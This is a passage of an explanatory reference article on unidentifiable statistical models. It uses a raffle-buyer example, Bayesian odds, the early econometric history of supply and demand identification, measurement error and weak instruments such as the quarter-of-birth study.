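# Unidentifiable models: when different explanations predict the same behaviour

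## What it means for a model to be unidentifiable

In statistics, a model is unidentifiable when two or more versions of it give the same probability distribution over everything an observer can see. The versions may differ completely in how they explain the observations, but collecting more data of the same kind cannot show which is right. Economists encountered the problem as early as the 1910s, and Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, gave it a general form. It also arises in epidemiology, psychology and engineering, and is a persistent difficulty in inferring what people believe or want from what they do, because beliefs and wants affect behaviour together.

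### A buyer and a raffle

Suppose a raffle has a single prize. A buyer thinks she has chance p of winning it, the prize is worth v dollars to her, and she will pay up to p times v dollars for a ticket. An observer records which of the sellers' prices she accepts and which she refuses. He wants to know p and v but can't see either of them.

A *candidate model* is one fully specified guess about her, such as "p is 0.5 and v is 40", written (0.5, 40) for short. The *model class* is the set of all candidates under consideration, here every pair with p above 0 and at most 1, and v above 0. The *observables* are whatever the observer can record, here her answers to the quoted prices. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and every candidate implies one. The policy for (0.5, 40) is to always accept a price of 20 dollars or less and always refuse a higher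 one.

Now take a buyer with (0.25, 80), who thinks she has half the chance of winning but values the prize twice as much. A quarter of 80 is 20, so she too accepts at 20 or less and refuses above it. So do a buyer with (1, 20), who is sure she will win but values the prize much less, and a buyer with (0.1, 200). All of them give the same answer at every price, so no record of accepted and refused prices can distinguish them, however long it is and whichever prices the sellers choose.

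### The definition

Write θ for a candidate and P_θ for the probability distribution that θ gives to the observables. (In the raffle this is the distribution of her answers, given the prices. The prices come from the sellers and have nothing to do with θ.) Two candidates θ₁ and θ₂ are *observationally equivalent* if P_θ₁ = P_θ₂. A class is *identifiable* if different candidates always give different distributions, so that

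P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂.

A model is unidentifiable if two different candidates produce the same distribution. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, give two equivalent conditions for identifiability. The first is that the mapping from candidates to distributions is injective, meaning that no two candidates produce the same distribution. The second is that every group of observationally equivalent candidates has exactly one member. The raffle example fails both conditions, because there is one group for each highest price she will pay, and each group has infinitely many members. The group for 20 dollars, for example, contains every pair (p, 20/p).

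Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, give a purely statistical example in which a quantity X follows a normal distribution with mean μ₁ − μ₂. Enough observations of X determine this difference, but not μ₁ and μ₂ themselves, because infinitely many pairs have the same difference. If the observer knows from another source that μ₂ is three times μ₁, then a difference of −4 implies that μ₁ = 2 and μ₂ = 6. The variance of X can be determined with or without this extra fact.

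### Why more data leave the odds where they were

Even a long record cannot make one of two equivalent candidates more plausible relative to the other. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.

The *likelihood* of a candidate is the probability it gives to the data that the observer actually recorded. The *prior odds* of two candidates are the ratio of their probabilities before the data come in, and the *posterior odds* are the same ratio afterwards. For candidates M₁ and M₂ and data D, Bayes' rule reads

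P(M₁ | D) / P(M₂ | D) = [P(M₁) / P(M₂)] × [P(D | M₁) / P(D | M₂)].

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. Suppose the observer starts out thinking (0.5, 40) is three times as probable as (0.25, 80), and then sees the buyer accept at 12, accept at 19 and refuse at 25. Both candidates give this record probability 1, so the ratio of the likelihoods is 1 and the odds are still three to one. Every later answer also multiplies the odds by 1, so they never change. The observer can, however, rule out (0.5, 80) after the refusal at 25, because that buyer would have paid up to 40 and the refusal therefore has probability 0 under that candidate.

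In *Task-Aware Identifiability*, Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026) prove in general that if two states give the same distribution for one observation through a fixed channel, they give the same distribution for any number of independent observations through it. This is because the distribution of m such observations is the product of m copies of the distribution of one. They also show that if two equivalent states are equally probable at the start and call for different answers, the best possible rule for guessing the answer is wrong half the time.

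The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes what normally happens as evidence accumulates: the posterior probabilities of false hypotheses very probably approach 0. This applies to false hypotheses whose predictions differ from those of the true one. If a false hypothesis makes exactly the same predictions as the true one, no amount of evidence changes their relative probabilities.

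Bayesian statisticians have disagreed, at least in tone, about how much unidentifiability matters. Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971, in a passage that Gustafson reprints in *Concluding Thoughts*, that it causes no real difficulties for a Bayesian. San Martin and Gonzalez (2010) quote a 2000 paper by Eberly and Carlin that goes further and calls identifiability "in some sense" a non-issue. The argument is that a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to 1) gives a proper posterior, so the analyst always gets an answer. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, grants that the analysis is always possible with a proper prior but adds that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior.

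The observer's opinion about p can still change, however. Suppose he considers three candidates, with prior probability 20% on (0.5, 40), 20% on (0.25, 80) and 60% on (0.5, 80). He begins 80% confident that her p is 0.5. Her refusal of a ticket at 30 dollars eliminates (0.5, 80) and leaves the other two at 50% each. His confidence that p is 0.5 has dropped from 80% to 50%, but the odds between (0.5, 40) and (0.25, 80) are still one to one. He learned something about her highest price, and this changed his opinion about p because the two were related in his prior. If they had been independent in his prior, his opinion about p would not have changed.

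The Bayesian definition of unidentifiability allows for this. Cole (2017), in lecture slides, gives the version that the statistician Philip Dawid proposed in 1979. Split the unknowns into θ₁ and θ₂; then θ₂ is not identifiable if its distribution given θ₁ and the data x is the same as its distribution given θ₁ alone:

f(θ₂ | θ₁, x) = f(θ₂ | θ₁).

In the raffle, θ₁ is the highest price she will pay and θ₂ is p. Once the observer knows that she pays up to 20, her individual answers add no information about p. The optimists are right that a Bayesian can still calculate a result, but any difference it shows between equivalent candidates comes from the prior. A second observer with a different prior would reach a different conclusion from the same data, and collecting more of her answers would not settle the disagreement.

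### What the observer does learn

The observer can still learn something from the record. After she accepts at 19 dollars and refuses at 21, he knows the highest price she will pay is between the two, and as the sellers try prices closer together, he can narrow it down to 20. So p times v is 20. Since p is a probability and cannot exceed 1, v is at least 20. He can therefore rule out a buyer who values the prize at 15 dollars, however optimistic she is about winning. But v has no upper limit, because a smaller p can always make up for a larger v.

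Statisticians call this *partial identifiability*, meaning that the data fix some features of the model, or narrow it to a set, without fixing it completely. Dufour and Hsiao define a single feature as identifiable when all observationally equivalent candidates have the same value for it. The product p times v meets this definition, as does whether v is at least 20, but p and v separately do not. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) applies the same criterion to the question of what a different way of observing would be worth. Equivalent candidates can have many different internal structures and still give the same value for what the investigator wants to know, in which case the ambiguity does not matter for that purpose.

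Whether this is a problem for the observer depends on what he wants to sell the woman. The 20 dollar figure is all he needs to sell her tickets to this raffle. But to sell her the prize itself, he needs to know v, and his record is consistent with any value from 20 dollars upwards.

### Changing what the observer can see

Now somebody tells the buyer that the true chance of winning is 0.5. If she believes it and values the prize as much as before, the most she will pay becomes half of v, whatever her earlier estimate was.

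| Candidate (p, v) | Highest price on her own estimate | Highest price once she hears that the chance is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 40) | 20 | 20 |
| (0.25, 80) | 20 | 40 |
| (1, 20) | 20 | 10 |

After the announcement, a single quote of 30 dollars separates (0.5, 40) from (0.25, 80), which ten thousand quotes before it could not do. The two settings together identify the whole class, because v is twice the new highest price and p is the old highest price divided by v.

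The buyer still has the same p and v that produced her earlier answers. Only the observables have changed, so it makes little sense to call a model unidentifiable without saying from which observables. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines identifiability as a property of the relation between what the investigator knows and what the investigator is trying to learn. *Identifiability and Information-Based Inference for Epidemic Transmission Models Under Partial Observation* (2026) likewise treats the identifiability of disease outbreak models as depending jointly on how the epidemic develops and how investigators observe it. Jiao and colleagues give an example from vision. In their idealised model of a single camera, without texture, motion or a known scale, corridors of different depths can produce the same image. More images of the same kind will not reveal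 the depth, but their result does not rule out that a sensor could do so if its actions changed how it observes.

The announcement also helps explain a definition in Clifton (2021), *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*. Clifton treats modelling an agent as forming beliefs about its policy from its behaviour, and calls the model unidentifiable if no amount of data "from the environment in question" can settle exactly which policy the agent follows. The buyers (0.5, 40) and (0.25, 80) act alike in every situation that the original record covers. A full policy also covers what a buyer does after an announcement, which is where these two differ, and the original record contains no announcements.

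### Changing the class

The separation in the table depends on the assumption that the buyer believes what she hears. Suppose the class also includes buyers who ignore announcements. A buyer with (0.25, 80) who ignores them pays up to 20 both before and after, exactly like a buyer with (0.5, 40) who believes them. The ambiguity returns because the class has grown, even though the observables are unchanged. The observer could also ask her what she thinks her chances are, as some experimenters do with their subjects, but then he has to assume something about how honestly she answers.

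Shrinking the class can make a model identifiable. If the prize is a 40-dollar banknote and the observer assumes that it is worth exactly 40 dollars to her, the only candidates left are those with v = 40, and a highest price of 20 means that p is 0.5. As Koopmans and Reiersol observed, identifiability always depends on the class. The data alone could not determine p, so the conclusion about p is only as reliable as the assumption about the banknote.

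The observer can also shrink the class easily by picking one candidate from each group of equivalents and discarding the rest. Florens and Simoni point out that this turns an unidentifiable class into an identifiable one. For example, the observer might keep only the candidates with p = 0.5, describe the buyer as (0.5, 40), and predict all her answers to the original quotes correctly. A value fixed by convention because the data cannot determine it is called a *normalisation*, and it is harmless only if no later conclusion depends on it. In this case, a later conclusion could easily depend on the choice of p. If the buyer is really (0.25, 80), the observer will expect her to stop at 20 dollars after the announcement, but she will go on to 40.

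### Misspecified classes and noisy data

A class of models is misspecified when it does not contain the true process (for example, if the buyer pays whatever her sister paid), but a class can be unidentifiable even when it does contain the true process. Data are noisy when the candidates' distributions differ but chance variation hides the difference in a short record, and a longer record would reveal it. If the difference is too small for the available data to show reliably, statisticians call this weak identifiability.

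Adding noise does not make the model identifiable either. If the buyer makes mistakes, her probability of accepting falls gradually as the price rises past p times v. The candidates (0.5, 40) and (0.25, 80) still predict the same distribution of choices, provided that her mistakes depend only on the price and that product. Noise can also introduce a new ambiguity. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) infers people's beliefs from their choices in experiments. The payoff R for a correct answer and the scale σ of the noise enter its model only as the ratio R/σ, so doubling both leaves every choice probability unchanged.

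Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, separated the two difficulties by splitting inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to their probability distribution, and the second from that distribution to the behaviour behind it. More quotes from more sellers help the raffle's observer with the first step. Even if he knew the distribution of her answers perfectly, every pair with p times v equal to 20 would still fit it.

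## How economists defined identification, 1915 to 1950

Textbooks usually introduce the identification problem with supply and demand. Morgan (2009), in *The evolution of identification questions*, traces this to the first econometricians, who ran into the problem while estimating how strongly demand responds to price. Their records held the prices and quantities at which goods changed hands, and each pair depended on both buyers and sellers, much as the raffle buyer's answers depended on both her beliefs and her wants.

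### Pig iron

In 1914 the economist Henry L. Moore published *Economic Cycles*, which compared changes in price with changes in output for various goods. For crops, price fell when output rose, as expected of a demand curve. For pig iron, the crude iron that manufacturers buy as a raw material, price rose with output. Moore presented this as a new law of demand for producers' goods.

Philip Wright, then teaching economics at Harvard, reviewed the book in 1915 and argued that Moore's upward-sloping "demand" curve for pig iron could well be a supply curve. The editorial *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) sets out his explanation. Rainfall changes how much farmers bring to market. If demand for food stays roughly the same, the recorded prices and quantities lie along the demand curve. But rainfall also affects business conditions, which change manufacturers'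 demand for pig iron. When that demand rises, producers sell more pig iron at a higher price, so the recorded prices and quantities lie along the supply curve.

Stock and Trebbi (2003), in *Who Invented Instrumental Variable Regression?*, call Wright's review the first known description in English of the identification problem in an empirical setting. They note that Lenoir had explained the problem in French in 1913, and that Lehfeldt made the same suggestion as Wright about Moore's curve later in 1915.

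Whether Moore blundered is less clear. The story that he mistook supply for demand began with these two reviews, and *The Folklore of H. L. Moore on the Demand for Pig Iron* (1992) treats it as folklore. Moore said that his curves described the average changes society was "actually undergoing", and he preferred them to textbook curves that hold everything else equal. His pig iron curve may have been a perfectly good summary of past years. Wright's objection matters once somebody acts on the curve. If the producers doubled or trebled their output in the expectation of higher prices, he wrote, Moore "would not stand high as a prophet among producers of pig iron".

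### Two markets with the same price record

The difficulty is easier to see with numbers. Let p now stand for the price of a good and q for the quantity sold, and suppose that both curves are straight lines:

demand: q = a − bp + u

supply: q = c + dp + w

The slopes b and d are positive. The disturbances u and w are unrecorded shifts in the two curves. We assume that both are normally distributed with mean zero and uncorrelated with each other.

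This leaves six unknowns: a, b, c, d and the variances of u and w. Price and quantity are then jointly normal, so two means, two variances and one covariance fully describe their distribution. Even with unlimited data, an observer would have only these five numbers from which to work out the six unknowns.

Say that the price averages 10 dollars with variance 1, the quantity averages 40 with variance 3, and their covariance is 1. Price and quantity tend to rise together, as they did for pig iron. Here are two candidates that fit:

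| | Demand | Supply | Variance of u | Variance of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | q = 50 − p + u | q = 20 + 2p + w | 6 | 3 |
| Candidate B | q = 70 − 3p + u | q = 25 + 1.5p + w | 18 | 2.25 |

In both A and B, the curves cross on average at a price of 10 and a quantity of 40. Solving A's two equations gives p = 10 + (u − w)/3, so the variance of the price is (6 + 3)/9 = 1. Solving B's gives p = 10 + (u − w)/4.5, so the variance is (18 + 2.25)/20.25 = 1. The variance of the quantity and its covariance with the price also match. Yet buyers in B respond to price three times as strongly as buyers in A.

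There are infinitely many other candidates. Because u equals q + bp − a, and w equals q − dp − c, the two disturbances are uncorrelated only if

3 + (b − d) − bd = 0, or equivalently (b + 1)(d − 1) = 2.

Any positive b has a matching d, so the record does not limit the demand slope. It does restrict the supply slope to values between 1 and 3.

Koopmans explains how such false equations arise with a story about a prankster who knows the true equations. The prankster multiplies each equation by a weight, adds the results and presents the sum as the demand equation. He uses a different pair of weights to make a false supply equation. Every price and quantity that satisfies the true equations also satisfies the false ones, so no statistical analysis can expose him as long as his slopes have the right signs. For example, B's demand equation is 5/3 of A's demand equation minus 2/3 of A's supply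 equation, and B's supply equation is 1/6 of A's demand equation plus 5/6 of A's supply equation.

Koopmans allows the disturbances to be correlated, which gives the prankster a wide choice of weights. He adds in a footnote that requiring them to be independent could expose the fraud. Most mixtures would fail this requirement, but the weights that turn A into B leave the new disturbances uncorrelated, which makes them independent if they are jointly normal.

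Candidates A and B give the same forecast of next year's prices in an unchanged market, but different forecasts if the government starts to charge sellers a tax of 3 dollars per unit. Under A, the price to buyers rises from 10 to 12 dollars and sales fall from 40 to 38. Under B, the price rises only to 11 dollars and sales fall to 37. Koopmans makes this difference the main reason for caring about identification. The distribution of past observations is enough for prediction while the behaviour behind it stays the same, but a policy often changes one part of that behaviour, and the economist then needs to know the parts separately.

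### A variable that shifts one curve

Wright published a solution in 1928, in an appendix to a book about tariffs on animal and vegetable oils. His idea was to find an outside factor that affects demand but not the costs of supply, or the reverse, and he applied it to butter and flaxseed. Some historians credited the appendix to his son Sewall, a geneticist whose statistical methods it used, but Stock and Trebbi compared the two men's writing styles and concluded that the father wrote it.

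Koopmans uses rainfall during the growing or gathering of a crop. Suppose that A describes a market for wild berries, and that each extra unit of rain adds 3 to the quantity pickers will supply at any given price. With r for rainfall above or below its average, supply becomes

q = 20 + 2p + 3r + w,

while demand is still q = 50 − p + u. Solving the pair shows that one more unit of rain lowers the price by 1 on average and raises the quantity by 1. Rain has moved the market along the demand curve, whose slope must be −1. Under B's demand curve, a fall of 1 in the price would go with a rise of 3 in the quantity, however strongly rain affected supply. An observer who records rainfall as well as price and quantity can therefore rule B out.

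In general,

−b = cov(q, r) / cov(p, r).

The formula works only if rain changes the price, since otherwise it divides zero by zero. Rain must also not affect demand directly or be correlated with u. Suppose each unit of rain also keeps some shoppers at home, cutting the quantity demanded at any given price by 1.5. The price then falls by 1.5, the quantity sold stays the same, and the formula gives a demand slope of zero instead of the true −1.

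A mixture of the two equations can no longer pass for the demand equation, because any share of the supply equation would bring in rainfall, and the disturbance can't absorb the rainfall because it has to be independent of it. A mixture can still pass for the supply equation, which already contains rainfall. To identify supply, the observer needs something that shifts only demand, such as buyers' incomes, or has to assume that the disturbances are uncorrelated. Stock and Trebbi report that the two Wrights pointed out this second route in 1934. In the berry market, b is known to be 1 from the rainfall data. Among years with equal rainfall, the variances and covariance are the same as before, so if the disturbances are uncorrelated, (b + 1)(d − 1) = 2, which gives d = 2.

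For larger systems of linear equations, Koopmans states a counting rule. If there are G equations, and the only restrictions are that certain variables do not appear in certain equations, an identifiable equation must leave out at least G − 1 of the system's variables, or one variable when there are two equations. The rule is necessary but not sufficient, because the omitted variables must also matter in the other equations. Demand for berries leaves out rainfall and so satisfies the rule, but if rain had no effect on supply, the demand slope would remain unidentifiable even with rainfall records.

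### Structures, models and features

Koopmans and Reiersol stated this reasoning without the economics, so that it could apply to any theory that explains observations by something underlying them. They used "model" for what this reference calls a model class.

| Koopmans and Reiersol's term | Term used here | In the market for one good |
|---|---|---|
| Latent variables | Latent variables | The disturbances u and w |
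| Observed variables | Observables | Price and quantity |
| Structure | Candidate model | Candidate A |
| Model | Model class | Every allowed choice of the six unknowns |
| Equivalent structures | Observationally equivalent candidates | A and B |
| Identifiable parameter or characteristic | Identifiable feature | The average price |

A structure consists of a specific probability distribution for the latent variables and a specific set of equations that determines the observed variables from the latent ones. Each structure generates exactly one distribution of the observed variables.

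Koopmans and Reiersol apply the term "identifiable" to single features of a structure as well as to whole structures, so p times v in the raffle would count as identifiable. In an example from Koopmans, demand depends on price and on both this year's and last year's income, while supply depends on price alone. The price slope of demand is unidentifiable, but the ratio of the two income coefficients is identifiable, because mixing some of the supply equation into the demand equation multiplies both coefficients by the same weight. The observer can therefore learn how much last year's income matters relative to this year's.

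The same thing happens in psychology, where researchers use factor analysis to explain people's scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities. If a score equals 3 times verbal ability plus numerical ability, it also equals 2 times the sum of the two abilities plus their difference. A psychologist who treats the sum and the difference as the basic abilities, and rewrites every other test in the same way, will fit the scores just as well. L. L. Thurstone dealt with this by assuming that each ability plays no part in some of the tests. Koopmans and Reiersol worked out how strong such an assumption must be to leave only one set of abilities.

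### Errors in the records

Their simplest example concerns measurement error. Suppose an economist wants to know how much of each extra dollar of income households spend. True spending equals α + β × true income. She sees only recorded income and spending, each equal to the true figure plus an error with mean zero. The errors are jointly normal and independent of true income.

Suppose first that true income is also normal and that the two errors are independent of each other. The records are then jointly normal, so once again five numbers describe them completely. In thousands of dollars, let the variance of recorded income be 100, the variance of recorded spending 48, and their covariance 60. Write s for the variance of true income, and e₁ and e₂ for the errors in income and spending. Then

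100 = s + var(e₁)

48 = β²s + var(e₂)

60 = βs.

A variance can't be negative, so s is at most 100, and β = 60/s is at least 0.6. Similarly, β²s, which equals 60β, is at most 48, so β is at most 0.8. Every value in between fits perfectly. If β is 0.75, true income has variance 80 and the error variances are 20 and 3. If β is two thirds, the three variances are 90, 10 and 8. In general, when the covariance is positive,

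cov(y₁, y₂)/var(y₁) ≤ β ≤ var(y₂)/cov(y₁, y₂),

where y₁ is recorded income and y₂ recorded spending. The lower end is the slope an ordinary regression of spending on income would give, and it is correct only if the income records contain no error. The upper end is correct only if the spending records contain none.

This is partial identifiability, which economists also call set identification. The slope is unidentifiable, yet the economist has learned that households spend between 60 and 80 cents of an extra dollar. More records will help her locate the two ends more precisely but won't narrow the range between them. Outside knowledge could narrow it. If she knows that the error variance in income is at most 10, then s is at least 90 and β is at most two thirds. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, traces the treatment of measurement error as an identification problem to the Norwegian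 economist Ragnar Frisch in 1934, and notes that Tamer credits Frisch with the first example of set identification.

The interval depends on the errors being independent of each other. Koopmans and Reiersol allow them to be correlated, and then any slope can fit if true income varies little enough. A slope of −2, for example, would mean that households cut their spending by 2 dollars for each extra dollar they receive. That slope fits the same five numbers if true income has variance 1 and the errors have variances 99 and 44 and covariance 62.

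If true income is not normal, however, the slope is identifiable even with correlated errors. Incomes are often skewed, with a long tail of high earners. One measure of skew is the third central moment, the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is zero for a normal variable. The normal error therefore adds nothing to it, so if true income has a third central moment of 500, recorded income does too. The errors also drop out when each household's squared deviation from mean recorded income is multiplied by its deviation from mean recorded spending and the products are averaged. This average equals 500β, so if it is 375, β must be 375/500 = 0.75.

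Higher moments can also identify the model when the distribution is symmetric but not normal. Koopmans and Reiersol's proof covers any distribution of records that differs from the normal in at least one suitable moment of third or higher order.

This calculation depends on the errors being normal. If the error in recorded income were skewed, with a third central moment of 100, the economist would find 600 instead of the expected 500 and calculate a slope of 0.625. She could avoid this mistake if she knew that the errors were independent of each other. Roy Geary had already given a similar proof for that case, without requiring normality. Either way, she needs information about the errors that she cannot get from the five numbers.

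### Assumptions chosen for convenience

An economist who has only the interval from 0.6 to 0.8 can get a single number, 0.6, by assuming that the income records contain no error. But Koopmans and Reiersol wrote that "scientific honesty demands" basing assumptions on prior knowledge of the subject, and possibly on simplicity, but not on a desire to make the quantities of interest identifiable.

The temptation is strong because the assumption does not worsen the fit. In the normal case, a slope of 0.6 with perfect income records fits the data exactly as well as every other slope in the interval. With a large sample the estimate will also look very precise, but it would look just as precise if the income records contained many errors and the true slope were 0.8. Lewbel describes a related warning by Milton Friedman in 1953 against using one set of criteria to select models and another to identify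 them.

Data can at least refute some assumptions. Koopmans and Reiersol call an assumption *observationally restrictive* if adding it reduces the set of distributions that the model class can produce. An assumption can never conflict with the data if the remaining candidates can still produce every distribution that the excluded ones could. Whether an assumption is testable therefore depends on the investigator's other assumptions. When true income is normal, perfect income records are compatible with any variances and covariance she might find, so she cannot test whether the records are perfect. When true income is skewed, perfect records imply that the regression slope and the slope from the third moments are equal. If she finds slopes of 0.6 and 0.75, either the records are imperfect or another part of her model is wrong.

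Suppose the observer of the berry market allows the disturbances to be correlated and relies on rainfall alone to identify demand. The assumption that rain has no direct effect on demand is then just sufficient, and he cannot test it. If he also assumes that pickers' wages affect only supply, he has a second way to calculate the demand slope. If rainfall gives a slope of −1 and wages give −3, at least one of his assumptions must be wrong, but he cannot tell which from the comparison. If the two slopes agree, he has some support for his assumptions, but not proof, because rain and wages could both affect demand directly in ways that bias the two slopes equally.

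Identifiability itself is sometimes testable too. A large enough sample will show whether rain affects the price of berries and whether recorded incomes are normally distributed, because both are facts about the distribution of the observations.

Koopmans was cautious about how much such tests could show. Each test depends on the remaining assumptions being true, and an investigator can often choose in several ways which assumptions to leave untested. If he also uses the same data to choose his model and to estimate it, the usual measures of precision lose their normal meaning. Koopmans added that nobody who builds a model of an economy really believes that one of its structures is exactly true. The builder can hope at most for a structure close enough to reality for the purpose at hand. The statistical theory of the time could test whether a set of structures contained the true one, but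 it offered no satisfactory way to choose a structure that was merely close enough.

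## Weak identifiability, and why theory starts from the exact case

Two raffle buyers with the same highest price, or two markets with the same price record, give exactly the same distribution of observations. Investigators more often face candidate explanations whose distributions differ slightly. Enough data will distinguish them, but that may be more data than anyone can collect.

### How many answers it takes

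Suppose the raffle buyer makes mistakes, so that she sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses the same price. Under one candidate model, M, she accepts a ticket at 20 dollars 50% of the time, and under a rival, R, 60% of the time. R is true, but the observer initially gives it a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. He wants to reach a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1.

By Bayes' rule, each acceptance multiplies the odds on R by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Ten typical answers, six acceptances and four refusals, multiply the odds by 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.22. He needs a factor of 171 to raise the odds from one ninth to 19.

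Logarithms turn these products into sums. When R is true, one answer adds to the logarithm of the odds, on average,

D(R‖M) = Σ R(x) ln [R(x) / M(x)].

The sum runs over the possible observations x, and R(x) and M(x) are the probabilities of x under the two candidates. Statisticians call D the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Here it equals 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.0201, and n independent answers add n times that amount on average. Since ln 171 is about 5.14, the observer needs about 255 answers (5.14/0.0201).

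| Acceptance rate under the true rival | Divergence per answer | Answers needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0201 | about 255 |
| 51% | 0.00020 | about 25,700 |
| 50.1% | 0.0000020 | about 2.6 million |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

When both rates are near one half, the divergence is roughly twice the square of the gap between them. Detecting a gap one tenth as wide therefore takes a hundred times as many answers.

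These figures are averages, and individual records vary a lot. With a true rate of 60%, the odds are still against R after 255 answers in about one record in six.

The observer may be able to do better by asking about a different price. Suppose that M and R give acceptance rates of 50% and 51% at 20 dollars, but 10% and 20% at 30 dollars. The divergence at 30 dollars is about 0.044, so 116 answers at that price provide as much evidence as 25,700 at 20 dollars. If M and R are observationally equivalent, no such price exists.

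### Flat directions

The raffle has two unknowns, and an observer may learn a lot about one combination of them and nothing about another. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, gave a general way to check for this, using the *Fisher information matrix*. The logarithm of the probability that a candidate gives to an observation changes at some rate as each unknown changes. These rates vary from one observation to the next, and the matrix lists their variances and covariances.

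The matrix determines how quickly the divergence grows around a candidate. For a small step δ away from it,

D ≈ ½ δᵀ I δ,

where I is the matrix. With a single unknown, the buyer's acceptance rate, the information at one half is 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4. A step of 0.01 then gives a divergence of ½ × 4 × 0.0001 = 0.0002, as in the table. Rothenberg proved that, under weak conditions, a candidate is *locally identifiable* exactly when this matrix is nonsingular. Locally identifiable means that the candidate has no observational equivalents in its immediate neighbourhood. A singular matrix has at least one direction in which δᵀ I δ is zero, so that small steps leave the likelihood flat.

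If a raffle buyer's mistakes depend only on the price and on p times v, the flat direction follows from how fast that product changes. At (0.5, 40), it changes at a rate of 40 as p rises and 0.5 as v rises. The information matrix for one answer is therefore proportional to a matrix with 40² = 1,600 and 0.5² = 0.25 on the diagonal and 40 × 0.5 = 20 off it. Its determinant is 1,600 × 0.25 − 20² = 0, so it is singular. Along the flat direction, v falls by 0.80 for every 0.01 that p rises. A step of that size leads to (0.51, 39.20), whose product is 19.99. An observer who keeps taking very small steps of this kind traces out the whole curve of equivalent candidates, v = 20/p.

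If she gives another answer after hearing, and believing, that the true chance of winning is 0.5, that answer depends on half of v and not on p. It therefore adds 0.25 to the second diagonal entry and leaves the other entries unchanged. The determinant becomes 1,600 × 0.5 − 20² = 400, so there is no longer a flat direction.

Suppose instead that she barely believes the announcement and moves only 2% of the way from her own estimate to 0.5. A buyer with (0.25, 80) then raises her highest price from 20 dollars to 20.40, whereas a buyer who fully believed the announcement would raise hers to 40. For the same pair of answers, the determinant is 0.16, which is not zero, so Rothenberg's condition still holds and the model is locally identifiable. But an observer who knows the 2% figure needs about 4,900 times as many answers to estimate v as precisely as he could for the buyer who fully believes.

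Rothenberg's condition also has gaps. *Identification in Parametric Models* (2022), a note with the same title as his paper, gives a compact example. Let an observation be normal with mean θ² and variance 1. Then θ = 1 and θ = −1 are observationally equivalent, although the information at each is 4. The condition misses this because it only rules out equivalent values nearby. At θ = 0 the information is zero, yet no other value of θ gives the same distribution. The theorem excludes this point because it requires the rank of the matrix to stay constant nearby. The divergence between θ and 0 is θ⁴/2, so moving the odds by a factor of 171 takes about 6,400 observations if the true θ is 0.2 and about 103,000 if it is 0.1. Halving the distance from 0 multiplies the number of observations needed by 16, instead of the usual four.

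The note's remedy is to minimise a distance between whole distributions instead of relying on the matrix. It credits Bowden (1973) with a version that uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In that version, a candidate is identifiable if no other candidate in the class has zero divergence from it.

### Quarters of birth

Economists learned about near failures of identification mainly through instruments, which are variables that shift one relation but not the other, as rainfall did in the berry market. If rain hardly affects the price, the formula for the demand slope divides by a number close to zero, so a small error in that number produces a large error in the slope.

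The best-known case is about schooling and pay. Comparing the pay of people with more and less schooling may mislead, because more able people may stay at school longer and also earn more. In 1991, Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used quarter of birth as an instrument for schooling. American laws typically required children to start school in the autumn of the year they turned six and to stay until they turned 16. Children born early in the year were older when they started, so they could leave with less schooling. Among men born in the 1930s, those born in the first quarter had about a tenth of a year less schooling than the rest and earned about 1.1% less.

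Because the effect on schooling is so small, any other link between birth season and pay seriously biases the estimate. Bound, Jaeger and Baker (1995), in *Problems With Instrumental Variables Estimation*, estimated that young children born in the first quarter came from families with about 2.4% less income per head. Other research had put the correlation between parents' and children's long-run incomes at 0.4 or more. Family background alone would then make first-quarter men earn about 0.95% less, which is nearly the whole observed gap. If that is right, the instrument is invalid, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

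They also showed that even a valid instrument biases the estimate if it is weak. Economists usually first predict each person's schooling from the instruments, then relate pay to the predicted schooling. If the instruments explain almost nothing, the prediction mostly fits chance patterns in the sample. The predicted schooling then contains the same mixture of ability and other influences as actual schooling, and the estimate moves towards the plain comparison of pay and schooling that the method was meant to improve on.

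At Krueger's suggestion, Bound and colleagues replaced the men's real quarters of birth with random ones. They used the same census records of 329,509 men and did this 500 times for each of four models. The models had many instruments because they combined quarter of birth with year of birth and, in two cases, with state of birth. The plain comparison gave a coefficient of 0.063, or roughly 6% more pay per year of school.

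| Number of instruments | Estimate with real quarters (standard error) | Average estimate with random quarters (average standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.081 (0.016) | 0.062 (0.037) |
| 28 | 0.060 (0.029) | 0.061 (0.039) |
| 180 | 0.083 (0.009) | 0.060 (0.015) |
| 178 | 0.081 (0.011) | 0.060 (0.015) |

The random quarters contained no information about schooling. Yet with 178 or 180 instruments built from them, a researcher would typically have reported an effect four standard errors from zero. The only sign of a problem was the first-stage F statistic, which stayed close to 1. This statistic measures how much the instruments explain compared with what chance would produce.

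Dufour and Hsiao say the random quarters produced estimates and standard errors "very similar" to those from the real quarters. That is fair for the model with 28 instruments, but in the other three models the real quarters gave estimates of about 0.08 and the random ones about 0.06. So the real quarters may well have carried some information, but the experiment shows that nobody could have judged this from the final estimates and their standard errors.

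### A theory for instruments that stay weak

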